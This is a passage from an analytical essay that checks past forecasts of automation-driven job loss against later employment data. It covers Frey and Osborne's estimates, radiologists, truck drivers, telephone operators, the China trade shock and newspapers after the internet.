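These comparisons end before generative AI was in wide use. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, extended the test to 2024. They took 70 occupations, grouped them by Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and calculated how employment and wages had changed since 2019. (They couldn't easily start earlier, because the official classification of occupations had changed after 2018.)

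On average, employment fell by 3 per cent in the high-risk occupations and 6 per cent in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 per cent in the low-risk ones. Low-risk work again did best, but the high-risk group should have done worse than the moderate-risk group if the probabilities measured the danger well.

The likely reason is one very small occupation, models, which had a risk score of 98 per cent. There were only 2,700 models in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but their employment rose by 131 per cent, and Broady and colleagues gave every occupation equal weight. Without models, the average change in the high-risk group goes from about −3 per cent to about −6 per cent, the same as in the moderate-risk group. The low-risk average has a similar weakness, because it includes a 55 per cent rise among prosthodontists, dentists who specialise in replacing teeth. The roughly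 600 prosthodontists employed in 2019 count for as much in that average as 3 million customer service representatives do in the moderate-risk average.

Medians are less sensitive to such cases. The median change was about −3.5 per cent for high-risk occupations, −7.5 per cent for moderate-risk ones and +0.5 per cent for low-risk ones. By this measure, low-risk occupations did modestly better than the rest, and there is no sign that high-risk occupations did worse than moderate-risk ones.

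Wages rose by 26 per cent in the high-risk group, 21 per cent in the moderate-risk group and 22 per cent in the low-risk group. But the high-risk group includes people who work as models, whose wages rose by 124 per cent. Without them, the group's figure is about 23 per cent, so pay grew at much the same rate in all three groups.

The 70 occupations also don't represent all 702, because they came from a list of the 80 with the highest or lowest "AI applicability". The pandemic disrupted many of them for reasons unrelated to automation, and Broady and colleagues state that their figures don't show what caused any of the changes.

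Tomlinson and colleagues built a newer measure, AI applicability, from 200,000 anonymised conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2024. It combines how much of an occupation's work people brought to Copilot, how often Copilot completed the task, and how much of the activity it could help with. Broady and colleagues found that total employment in the 38 occupations with the highest scores rose from almost 8.3 million in 2019 to 8.62 million in 2024, or about 4 per cent. In the 35 with the lowest scores, which mostly involve manual work or operating machinery, it fell by about 1 per cent. These are totals, so tiny occupations can't distort them. But the growth is weak evidence about what generative AI does to jobs, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022 and employment in the high-scoring group fell slightly between 2023 and 2024.

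Telemarketers look like the clearest success for the original ranking. Frey and Osborne gave the job the highest probability of automation, 99 per cent, and the number of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent in five years. But it had also fallen by 51 per cent between 2008 and 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed that earlier fall mainly to "do not call" registries and caller ID, which reduced telemarketing without automating it. The Bureau expected a fall of only 14 per cent between 2019 and 2029, mainly because of digital marketing. The actual decline was far faster, and AI may have contributed, but the employment figures alone can't show that.

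### Which part of the estimate was wrong

Raw employment counts understate displacement because a growing population needs more of most services. Comparing high-risk with low-risk occupations corrects for part of this growth. The last column of the table shows how far employment in high-risk occupations fell short of the level it would have reached if it had grown as fast as employment in low-risk occupations.

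| Study | Coverage | High-risk occupations | Comparison group | High-risk shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgieff and Milanez | 21 countries, 2012–19 | +6% | +18% (low risk) | 10% |
| Coelli and Borland | United States, 2013–18 | +7.4% | +10.9% (all others) | 3% |
| Broady and colleagues | 70 US occupations, 2019–24, unweighted | −3% | +8% (low risk) | 10% |

If automation caused the whole shortfall, an assumption that favours the forecast, it removed between 3 and 10 per cent of the jobs in high-risk occupations. Those occupations held 47 per cent of US jobs, so the loss is between 1.5 and 5 per cent of all jobs. The periods are short, and Frey and Osborne allowed up to two decades, but the pace is far slower than readers of the headline expected.

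Employment in the high-risk occupations grew in both of the broad pre-pandemic studies, so movement into new occupations, including any reinstatement, can't account for most of the gap. For fast adaptation to explain it, machines would have had to take most of the high-risk jobs, and the displaced workers would have had to find other kinds of work quickly. Total employment would then have held up, but the high-risk occupations would have lost most of their workers.

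Handel argues that writers on automation tend to leave out the variety of jobs within an occupation, growth in demand, and the redefinition of jobs. Leaving out variety is an error about the initial shock, because variety means that machines can do less of an occupation's work than its title suggests. Handel cites Dana Remus and Frank Levy's finding that lawyers spend only about 4 per cent of their billed hours reviewing documents, the one legal task that was highly exposed to automation. An estimate that treats an occupation as uniform will overstate K whenever the exposed task is a small part of the job.

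Growth in demand caused by cheaper output also counts as part of the shock, because it reduces the direct effect (X). Handel suggests that this may happen in warehouses, where robots reduce the labour needed for each order while cheaper online shopping increases the number of orders. Frey and Osborne gave hand labourers and freight movers an 85 per cent probability of computerisation, but the number of these workers rose by 27.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018. Growth in demand caused by population growth is neither part of the shock nor adaptation to it.

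When software takes over part of a job, the employer can adapt by redefining the job and giving the worker other tasks, so nobody becomes unemployed. This can happen much faster than retraining for a new occupation, and it leaves almost no trace in employment data. The number of maids and housekeepers, for instance, fell by only 0.3 per cent between 2008 and 2018, although robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale since 2002. That figure does not show whether few of them worked alongside a robot or whether those who did spent the time saved on other cleaning.

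Most of the error probably lay in the initial shock. This includes variety and most of the growth in demand, along with the costs and regulations that slow adoption, which Frey and Osborne deliberately set aside. Redefinition of jobs could account for a substantial part of the rest, but measuring it would require repeated surveys of the tasks people do in the same jobs. There is also some evidence of adaptation on a larger scale. Georgieff and Milanez found that workers with little education had become even more concentrated in high-risk jobs, yet their employment rate had not fallen relative to that of other groups, largely because there were fewer such workers. Their numbers probably fell more because of decades of expanding education than because of any response to automation.

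The ranking of occupations by risk contained some information. High-risk occupations grew more slowly than low-risk ones before the pandemic, and low-risk ones did best after it, although the distinction between routine and non-routine work already provided much of this information. There was no comparable support for the scale of disruption that readers inferred from the 47 per cent figure.

The ranking also looks less plausible now for creative and social work. Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative or social jobs within the next decade or two. Broady and colleagues describe how quickly those barriers have weakened, citing a 2025 study in which language models scored 82 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence and people averaged 56. Writers now have one of the highest scores for AI applicability. The two decades end in 2033, but even if AI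 displaced large numbers of writers and application developers by then, that wouldn't support the 2013 estimate, which gave both occupations about a 4 per cent probability of automation.

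## Radiologists and truck drivers

Frey and Osborne never set a firm date for any occupation, which made their estimate hard to check. Other forecasters of the time named a single job and a deadline. Two of the best-known forecasts were about radiologists, who interpret medical scans, and truck drivers. Both deadlines have passed, and the United States now has more radiologists and more truck drivers than when the forecasts were made.

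### Hinton's forecast

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. He said people should stop training radiologists, and that deep learning would "obviously" do better than them within five years because it would get so much more experience. He then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already" (quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*). That longer deadline ran out in 2026. Many retellings leave out the ten years, but *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee 2017) shows that Hinton meant the longer estimate seriously enough to repeat it to the *New Yorker*.

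The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, thinks Hinton was well placed to predict that AI would take over diagnosis, but not to say whether hospitals should stop training radiologists. Gans admits that the argument seemed compelling at the time, and neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said his idea of the job came from one former student, who didn't much like people and had found a post that consisted entirely of interpreting scans.

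### What AI does in radiology now

In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa counts more than 700 radiology models that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 products. The tools find abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue. Wu (2026) adds in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that some now draft preliminary interpretations.

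Most of these models do a single task on a single kind of image, such as detecting lung nodules in chest CT scans. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of the models but a minority of the scans American hospitals perform. Mousa also reports that accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points when a model is used on images from a new hospital.

Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening. An analysis of 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics using early detection software performed 20 per cent more biopsies without finding more cancer. Modern AI did far better in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 100,000 women. According to results published in 2025, screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44 per cent less reading work. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram,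 and the saving came mostly from dropping the second reader. American clinics generally use only one reader, so they have less reading work to save.

The profession has grown. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before, and Mousa reports that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Mousa puts average pay at $520,000 in 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2015, although consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives $571,000 for 2025.

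Some of the evidence for a shortage of radiologists is about imaging technicians, who operate the scanners but don't interpret the results. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 of these technicians.

### Why capability did not displace radiologists

Hinton's student was unusual. A study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. The rest went on supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and checking orders. Software that read images perfectly would therefore have left most of the hospital job undone. The figure is old, though, and radiologists who work remotely probably spend much more of their day on images.

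Someone also has to take responsibility for the reading. The FDA allows most imaging software only to assist a doctor, who must still read the scan and sign the report. Software that works alone has to meet a much higher standard, including recognising and rejecting any image it can't handle. Malpractice insurers are wary because one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Mousa quotes standard contract language that limits cover to readings a licensed physician has reviewed.

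Payment rules also favoured a human reader. From 2001 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, paid radiologists an extra $7 for each screening mammogram they read with detection software. By 2010 radiologists were using the software for about 74 per cent of mammograms, but it displaced nobody because the fee went to a doctor who still had to read the image.

Finally, demand for scans can grow as reading them gets faster. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27 per cent more productive with plain X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs in the switch. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008.

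These figures give a rough estimate of how much demand would have to grow to keep every radiologist busy. If AI took over all the reading and the other 64 per cent of the work grew in line with the number of scans, hospitals would need 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56, times as many scans. That 56 per cent increase is slightly less than the rise from 2000 to 2008. Faster scanners contributed to that rise, so cheaper reading alone might not repeat it. An ageing population also adds to demand today, independently of AI.

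### Driverless trucks

Forecasters were just as confident about trucks. In February 2018 the entrepreneur Andrew Yang, who was starting a US presidential campaign, told the *New York Times* that a million truck drivers would be out of work within a few years, and that this would cause riots. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, described a scenario in which automation made up to 4.4 million of the 6.4 million professional drivers in the United States and Europe redundant by 2030.

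The official wage survey counted about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers in the United States in 2016. By May 2025 it counted 2.06 million, with median pay of $58,640, according to figures republished by Office Blues. The survey isn't designed for precise comparisons over time, but it would show a loss of a million drivers. More recent data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show that the number of people working for trucking companies, in any job, held steady at about 1.47 million between July and October 2026.

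Driverless freight has only just begun. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* reports that Aurora Innovation, the leading American company, expected to have ten trucks running without a driver at the end of 2025. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026. That is about what four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year, at roughly 100,000 miles each.

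Even those trucks saved little labour at first, because they still carried an observer at the request of one of Aurora's partners. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* explains that the company needed new hardware before it could run without one. The new trucks arrived in 2026, but in July *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网, reported that the truck makers PACCAR and Volvo had not yet approved running them with nobody aboard. Aurora's rival Kodiak had not started driverless long-haul service by September, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) gives its target as the end of the year.

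Paxton lists many companies that gave up earlier. Starsky Robotics and Locomation closed, TuSimple retreated from the United States, and Uber and Waymo abandoned their truck projects. Engineers had expected highways to be easier than city streets, as they are for human drivers. But a loaded truck at highway speed needs a long distance to stop, and a rare failure can be catastrophic.

Driverless taxis are further along than trucks. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. But Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months that summer, and its cars drove almost half their third-quarter miles without a passenger. Even so, the service is large enough that taxi and ride-hailing drivers will probably show how fast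 people adapt well before truckers do.

### Obstacles and responses

An obstacle belongs in the initial shock if it existed when the forecaster made the prediction and the forecaster could have found out about it. By this standard, Hinton should have counted nearly everything that protected radiologists. Doctors already had to sign reports and could be sued over them, the study of how radiologists spend their time was four years old, and the switch from film was over. For a later book, Gans and his co-authors looked into what radiologists do and listed five roles in medical imaging that people would keep, at least in the short and medium term.

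The forecasters of driverless trucks also overlooked existing rules. Drivers had to put out flares or other warning devices when a truck broke down on the road, which is difficult without a person on board. California had for years banned tests of autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds.

Later responses can speed up a technology as well as slow it down. The insurer Berkley now has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". By contrast, the maker of IDx-DR, a program that checks eye photographs for diabetic damage without a doctor, agrees to compensate clinics for the program's errors if they used it as directed. California lifted its ban on self-driving trucks in April 2026 and issued the first permits in August, but still requires a safety driver. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that the Teamsters union had sued days earlier to overturn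 the new rules, partly because the state had not studied their economic impact.

Some cases are part shock and part response. Insurers wrote the AI exclusions after the forecast, but diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, so a forecaster could have expected insurers to be cautious. Their general reluctance to insure an unsupervised machine is thus part of the initial shock, and only the particular clauses count as a response.

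A ban also protects a driver's job only while it remains in force, whereas a displaced driver who has found another job no longer depends on the trucking rules.

### Where each forecast went wrong

For radiologists, a generous estimate of capability (K) is 0.36, the share of time that hospital radiologists spent reading images. A generous estimate of adoption (U) is 0.48, because Mousa cites an estimate that 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all in 2024. Multiplying the two would give a shock of about 17 per cent if every task AI performed displaced a radiologist's labour. Instead, the number of radiologists rose. The largest error was therefore in the direct effect (X), because a doctor still read the scans and hospitals ordered more of them.

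The truck forecast failed much earlier in the chain, by overestimating how many drivers would be displaced. If Aurora's ten trucks each displaced three drivers by running almost around the clock, that would be 30 of 2 million drivers, or 0.0015 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Yang's million. Even if nine in ten of those 30 had quickly found other work, adaptation would explain only about 18 per cent of the error on the logarithmic scale.

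| Factor | Radiologists | Truck drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, K | Too high, since reading is only part of the job | Far too high for the first several years |
| Adoption, U | Too high, though many radiologists use AI | Far too high, with about ten trucks by the end of 2025 |
| Direct effect, X | Largest error, since doctors still read scans and demand grew | Unknown, and close to zero with an observer aboard |
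| Adaptation, A | Little displacement to offset | Barely tested |

Radiologists probably did adapt somewhat, if they spent the time AI saved on other duties. That would be similar to the redefinition of jobs that complicates the 2013 estimate, and just as hard to measure.

Gans calls radiology a canary in the coal mine and argues that its survival should make people more confident about other jobs. That is reasonable for work with similar protections. But many jobs don't require a licensed professional's signature, and demand for the work may not grow when it becomes cheaper. Hinton expects AI to replace call-centre workers for that reason.

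### Whether the forecasts were only early

Hinton still thinks AI will eventually read nearly all scans. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he admitted being off by about a factor of three, which would stretch his forecast from five years to 15, or until about 2031. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", although AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. If Katz is right, rules are the main thing keeping radiologists in work, and changing those rules could displace them quickly.

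The first sign that software was replacing radiologists would be regulators clearing it to read common scans alone, with insurers willing to cover the liability and health plans willing to pay for it. Even then, Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would prove right only if the time radiologists needed per scan fell faster than the number of scans rose. A drop in applications for training would be poor evidence, because students might have believed the forecast. Whatever happens in 2031, hospitals that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have worsened their shortage for a decade.

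For trucks, the things to watch are how many run with nobody aboard and whether driver employment falls while freight volumes hold up. Paxton reports that one carrier has agreed to buy 500 Aurora-powered trucks, and that production should reach 1,000 next year. If each truck replaced three drivers, a year's output would displace 3,000 people. Official projections on O*NET OnLine's *Oregon Employment Trends* page show 237,600 openings for heavy-truck drivers nationwide each year until 2034, so companies could absorb that loss by hiring slightly fewer people. Production would have to double every year from 2027 for driverless trucks to replace a million drivers by 2035. In the last years of that growth, displacement would exceed the normal number of openings, and drivers would need to find other work much faster than they have had to so far.

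## Telephone operators and the China trade shock

Too few radiologists and truck drivers have lost work to machines to show how fast displaced workers recover. But economists have traced what happened to two groups of American workers who lost their jobs in large numbers. Automatic switching replaced telephone operators between the world wars, and competition from China displaced factory workers after 2000. The second was a trade shock, not a new technology, but workers whose factory closes need new jobs whatever the cause. Economists assume that workers displaced by either trade or machines soon move to other industries or towns, and the China shock is the best test of that assumption.

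### One town at a time

In 1920 telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. About 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were operators at any one time. Many stayed only briefly, so about 14 per cent of such women born around 1900 did the job at some point. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that operators once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network.

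An operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Automatic exchanges let callers make the connection themselves by turning a dial. Inventors had working versions by the early 1890s, but AT&T began to adopt them only in 1919 and took until 1978 to finish. Dial service reached 32 per cent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. Adoption was very slow nationally, but each town switched over in a few minutes after engineers had spent two or three years preparing.

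Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used this uneven timetable to measure the effects. They dated each town's changeover from company records and thousands of local newspaper articles. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. A national slump or a change in attitudes to working women would have affected both towns, so if young women's employment fell in Lawrence but not in Lowell, automation is the likely reason.

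Feigenbaum and Gross made this comparison across 2,845 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Larger places tended to switch earlier, because manual exchanges became unwieldy as subscribers multiplied, so they allowed for different trends in larger and smaller places. Before the changeovers, young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards the number of young operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 per cent. That removed nearly 2 per cent of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in those towns.

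### What happened to the operators

Following the operators themselves was harder, because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogists' online family trees to link about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. They compared these women with operators in towns that had not switched, and with working neighbours of similar age and background.

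At the second census, operators from towns that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Women over 25, who more often made the job a career, fared worst. They were 12 to 14 points less likely to be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. On those figures, roughly half of the older women who lost their jobs to the machines were not working up to ten years later. Some may have been content to stop, but similar women in other towns had kept working.

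Those who stayed in work often moved to lower-paid occupations. Ten years later, their occupations paid about 5 per cent less than those of operators whose towns had not switched. This compares typical pay in each occupation, because census takers didn't ask about individual wages until 1940. Very few had found another job in the telephone industry.

A more encouraging earlier survey, reported by the US Women's Bureau in 1933, found that 51 of 78 displaced operators (65 per cent) in two cities were back in work after a year, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between, and many now earned less. If the same share of the remaining women had found work each year, fewer than 2 per cent would have been jobless after four years. The census results suggest that re-employment slows after the first year, probably because the people who are easiest to place find jobs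 first. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first year would have been much too optimistic about the older women.

### The young women who came after them

Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in employment among young women who reached working age after the changeover. The lost operator jobs were equal to 0.66 per cent of the group, but the share of the group in work changed by only 0.03 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs is unlikely but not quite ruled out.

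The occupations young women entered instead make the result more convincing. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often took office jobs with similar pay. Teenagers were more likely to wait tables for lower pay.

The reason those jobs appeared is less clear. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed such workers before, as when a doctor hires a stenographer to take patient notes. This resembles the reinstatement effect, although it involved an old task in a new setting. Cheaper telephone calls can't explain the growth, because companies usually raised their rates after a changeover. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that a fall in wages led employers to hire the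 newcomers, but their data could not rule out a wage change of 10 per cent in either direction.

The timing was also lucky, because young women who could no longer become operators were entering a growing market for office work. Between 1900 and 1950, the share of non-farm working women in white-collar jobs rose from about 20 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. But in the cities where the Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after a changeover. The 1966 Commission on automation similarly argued that, across the whole economy, displaced workers find jobs when demand is strong.

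### What economists expected from Chinese imports

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, trace the shock to the United States giving China permanent normal trade relations in 2000 and China joining the World Trade Organization in 2001. China's share of the manufactured goods that Americans bought rose from 2 per cent in 2000 to 7.9 per cent in 2007.

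Few economists expected the China trade shock to do lasting damage to particular places. In the standard models, imports from a low-wage country would lower the relative pay of less-skilled workers throughout the importing country. Workers would leave the industries and towns that were losing jobs, which would spread the loss thinly. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Places versus people* that earlier research had already given reasons to doubt this. A 1993 study found that people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less than similar workers, and a 2000 study found that less-educated people seldom left an area after a downturn.

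In 2013 Autor, Dorn and Hanson showed that the standard expectation was wrong. Areas that specialised in the same goods as China lost manufacturing jobs and did not gain enough other jobs to compensate while the shock was under way. Few people moved out. In a 2016 paper, Daron Acemoglu and others found further losses among firms that supplied the affected industries. Other researchers found similar regional damage in several rich countries, including Norway, Spain, France and Britain.

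Those early studies mostly covered the years up to 2007, so recovery could still have come later. *Places versus people* extends the evidence to 2019, using records that follow individual workers in 43 states. Autor and colleagues compared commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labour market) by how much Chinese competition their industries faced. American imports can also rise because American demand grows, so the researchers used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from Chinese supply.

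The table shows how a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average differed from an average zone. The job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000, and the last row is in percentage points.

| Outcome | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people in work | −1.4 | −1.0 |

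The manufacturing jobs never came back, and by 2019 the loss amounted to about one in seven. After ten years, growth in other work had made up for about 60 per cent of the jobs lost up to then. It then accelerated, and by 2019 the exposed zones had gained far more jobs than they had lost. Yet a smaller share of their people were working, because the population had grown faster than the number of jobs. (The gap in 2010 is statistically significant, and the one in 2019 is not.)

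### Places recovered better than people

Most of the new jobs went to people who had not been in the local workforce when the shock began. Some had been under 18 in 2000, and others were adults, many of them immigrants, taking their first recorded job in the United States. Manufacturing workers moving into other local jobs accounted for only 14 per cent of the fall in manufacturing employment and 6 per cent of the growth in jobs outside manufacturing. The new work was mainly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and 62 per cent of the net gain was in jobs that would have been in the bottom third of the pay distribution in 2000.

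Autor and colleagues also followed the people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2010, their employment rate was almost 1 percentage point lower in the more exposed zones. By 2019, the gap had shrunk to about a third of a percentage point, judging by the separate figures for those who stayed in manufacturing, changed sector or moved away. The chapter describes this both as a near-complete recovery and as a permanent fall, and the numbers fit the first description better.

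However, those numbers overstate the recovery. Autor and colleagues drop people from the comparison once they pass 64, so the 2019 figure excludes everyone who was over 45 in 2000. If the telephone operators are any guide, these older workers would have had the most trouble starting again.

Having a job is also a weak measure of recovery. Manufacturing workers who started in the bottom or middle third of the pay distribution became less likely to reach the top third, and people in well-paying industries often moved to worse-paying ones. Autor and colleagues conclude that these workers did not fully recover their lost earnings. Contrary to the models, they also became less likely to take a job in another area, and stayed where they were as they aged.

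A labour market can therefore adapt by person, when displaced workers find comparable work, or by cohort, when young people and newcomers take different jobs from those their predecessors held. Adaptation by cohort is easier, because a school leaver has no seniority to lose and no skills tied to the old trade. It can also spare people from dismissal. More than half of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment came from young people who never entered the factories, which is one reason to watch young workers' employment since 2022.

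Total employment doesn't distinguish between the two. Calculated from the number of jobs, A, the share of the shock that adaptation has offset, is 3.5 ÷ 1.4, or 2.5, for the exposed zones in 2019, which would mean they had recovered two and a half times over. Calculated from the share of people in work, the central estimate is that they had not recovered at all. Autor and colleagues write that adjustment was "neither slow nor stunted". That is defensible for the places, although their rebound took more than a decade, but it poorly describes what happened to a furniture worker who was 50 in 2000.

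### Disputes about the China findings

The main objection is that these studies compare some places with others. If cheap Chinese components helped employers everywhere, or if jobs grew in zones that faced little competition, the comparison can't show whether the country as a whole gained or lost. Autor and colleagues accept this, and their estimates should not be added up into a national total. Robert Feenstra and others calculated in 2019 that globalisation had, on balance, increased American manufacturing employment in the 2000s. Autor and colleagues reply that this is hard to reconcile with manufacturing's fall from 14.2 to 9.2 per cent of employment between 2000 and 2019. But automation could have caused that fall even while trade added jobs.

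For adaptation speed, though, who got the new jobs matters more than the national total. Nicholas Bloom and others found that about 40 per cent of the trade-induced shift from manufacturing to other work between 1997 and 2007 happened within companies, which might cut back a factory in one region and expand an office in another. The new jobs were real gains, but Autor and colleagues found that few factory workers moved with the work. Cheaper goods also helped consumers, including displaced workers, but did not give them new jobs.

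Workers may have stayed put because the places they might have moved to were losing jobs too. If so, a shock confined to fewer places might have produced more migration and a faster recovery. Autor and colleagues can't rule this out, nor can they say how much of the later rebound was due to trade. They estimate that the working-age population of the more exposed zones grew by about 5 per cent relative to other zones, but by only 3 per cent after allowing for earlier population patterns. If some of the new jobs would have come even without the trade shock, adaptation was weaker than the table suggests.

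Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States because they sold much more to China, and some Japanese regions gained jobs because of cheap Chinese parts. Recovery depended heavily on whether other employers were hiring, as it had for the telephone operators.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Economists noticed China's export boom before they noticed the damage it was doing. They were mainly wrong about the speed of adaptation, because they assumed that workers would move quickly enough to spread the loss. They may also have underestimated the initial shock, since they expected trade to have only modest effects. They didn't publish a dated forecast of local job losses, so we can't calculate how much of their total error was about adaptation speed.

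The telephone case is more mixed. People who feared that automation would leave the next generation of young women without work underestimated adaptation, since those women found other jobs almost at once. But people were right to worry about the operators themselves, and anyone who inferred from the steady employment rate that the operators had recovered would have been badly wrong. In both cases, the usual error about displaced workers was to overestimate how quickly they would adapt.

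## Newspapers, travel agents, shops and offices after the internet

In the early 1990s many people expected the internet to displace whole industries, as the dial had displaced telephone operators. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 predictions that 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it with 65 undergraduates in 2003. It is a good record of what people expected, but counting its hits and misses to judge forecasters' accuracy would be misleading, because the compilers chose the predictions after the internet had taken off.

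### Promises and dismissals

Richard Sclove, a public-policy researcher, told the *New York Times* in 1994 that online shopping would put more small shops and traditional downtowns out of business. According to Elon University, Larry Press, a professor of computer information systems, wrote that same year that its effects on employment over the coming century might be comparable to those of the move out of farming.

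Some people dismissed the internet just as confidently. In February 1995 the astrophysicist Clifford Stoll, who had been online for two decades, wrote in *Newsweek* that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper". He also ridiculed online shopping. In the extract kept by Elon University, he argued that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, that there was no trustworthy way to pay online, and that a network had no salespeople. Payment was a real obstacle in 1995, but Stoll treated it as permanent. He later called the article a "howler", according to the Houston Press.

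The economist Paul Krugman made a similar mistake in the magazine *Red Herring* in June 1998. He predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically because "most people have nothing to say to each other", and that by about 2005 its economic impact would look no greater than the fax machine's. According to Econlib (2014), he also expected jobs for IT specialists to start disappearing. Krugman was disputing Metcalfe's law, the idea that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of its users. Robert Metcalfe had made a mistaken forecast of his own, that the internet would collapse in 1996. Krugman later told the fact-checking site Snopes that he had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong".

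BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* defends the economic half of Krugman's forecast. In retail, at least, he wasn't far off by his own deadline of 2005, when online sales were only about 2.5 per cent of US retail sales.

Experts were still too optimistic about timing in the following decade. Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) revisited surveys in which technology experts had described the world they expected in 2020. In the earliest, 72 per cent agreed that the internet would make governments, businesses and other institutions significantly more efficient and responsive by 2020. Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council, one of the experts Elon went back to, said in November 2020 that he was "surprised how slowly it has all happened" and that it would take another ten years. The experts had volunteered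 for these surveys, so the percentages don't represent the whole field.

### Newspapers

The novelist Michael Crichton wrote in *Wired* in 1993 that the mass media would probably be gone within ten years, "vanished, without a trace". He expected this to include the *New York Times* and the commercial television networks, according to Slate's *Who You Calling Mediasaurus?* After the ten years had passed, he said, "I doubt I'm wrong, it's just too early" (quoted in Techdirt's *A Look Back At Michael Crichton's Mediasaurus Prediction*).

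Crichton had a point about newspapers, but most of the damage came after his deadline. Fortune (2025), drawing on a report by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, puts daily circulation at 50 to 60 million at the turn of the century and just over 15 million now. Newspapers employed 365,460 people in 2005 and employ 91,550 today. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* (reportearth) puts employment in 1990 at just over 450,000, so newspapers shed about a fifth of their jobs in the first 15 years and three quarters of the remainder in the next 20.

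Advertisements had paid for most of the information in newspapers. Much of newspapers' revenue came from classified advertising, such as help-wanted notices, which other websites could carry without employing reporters. A newspaper could therefore keep a reader by moving online and still lose most of the income that came with that reader, so the direct effect (X) was unusually large. Crichton had instead expected readers to leave because the product was poor, and he thought it outdated to regard information as filler between the advertisements.

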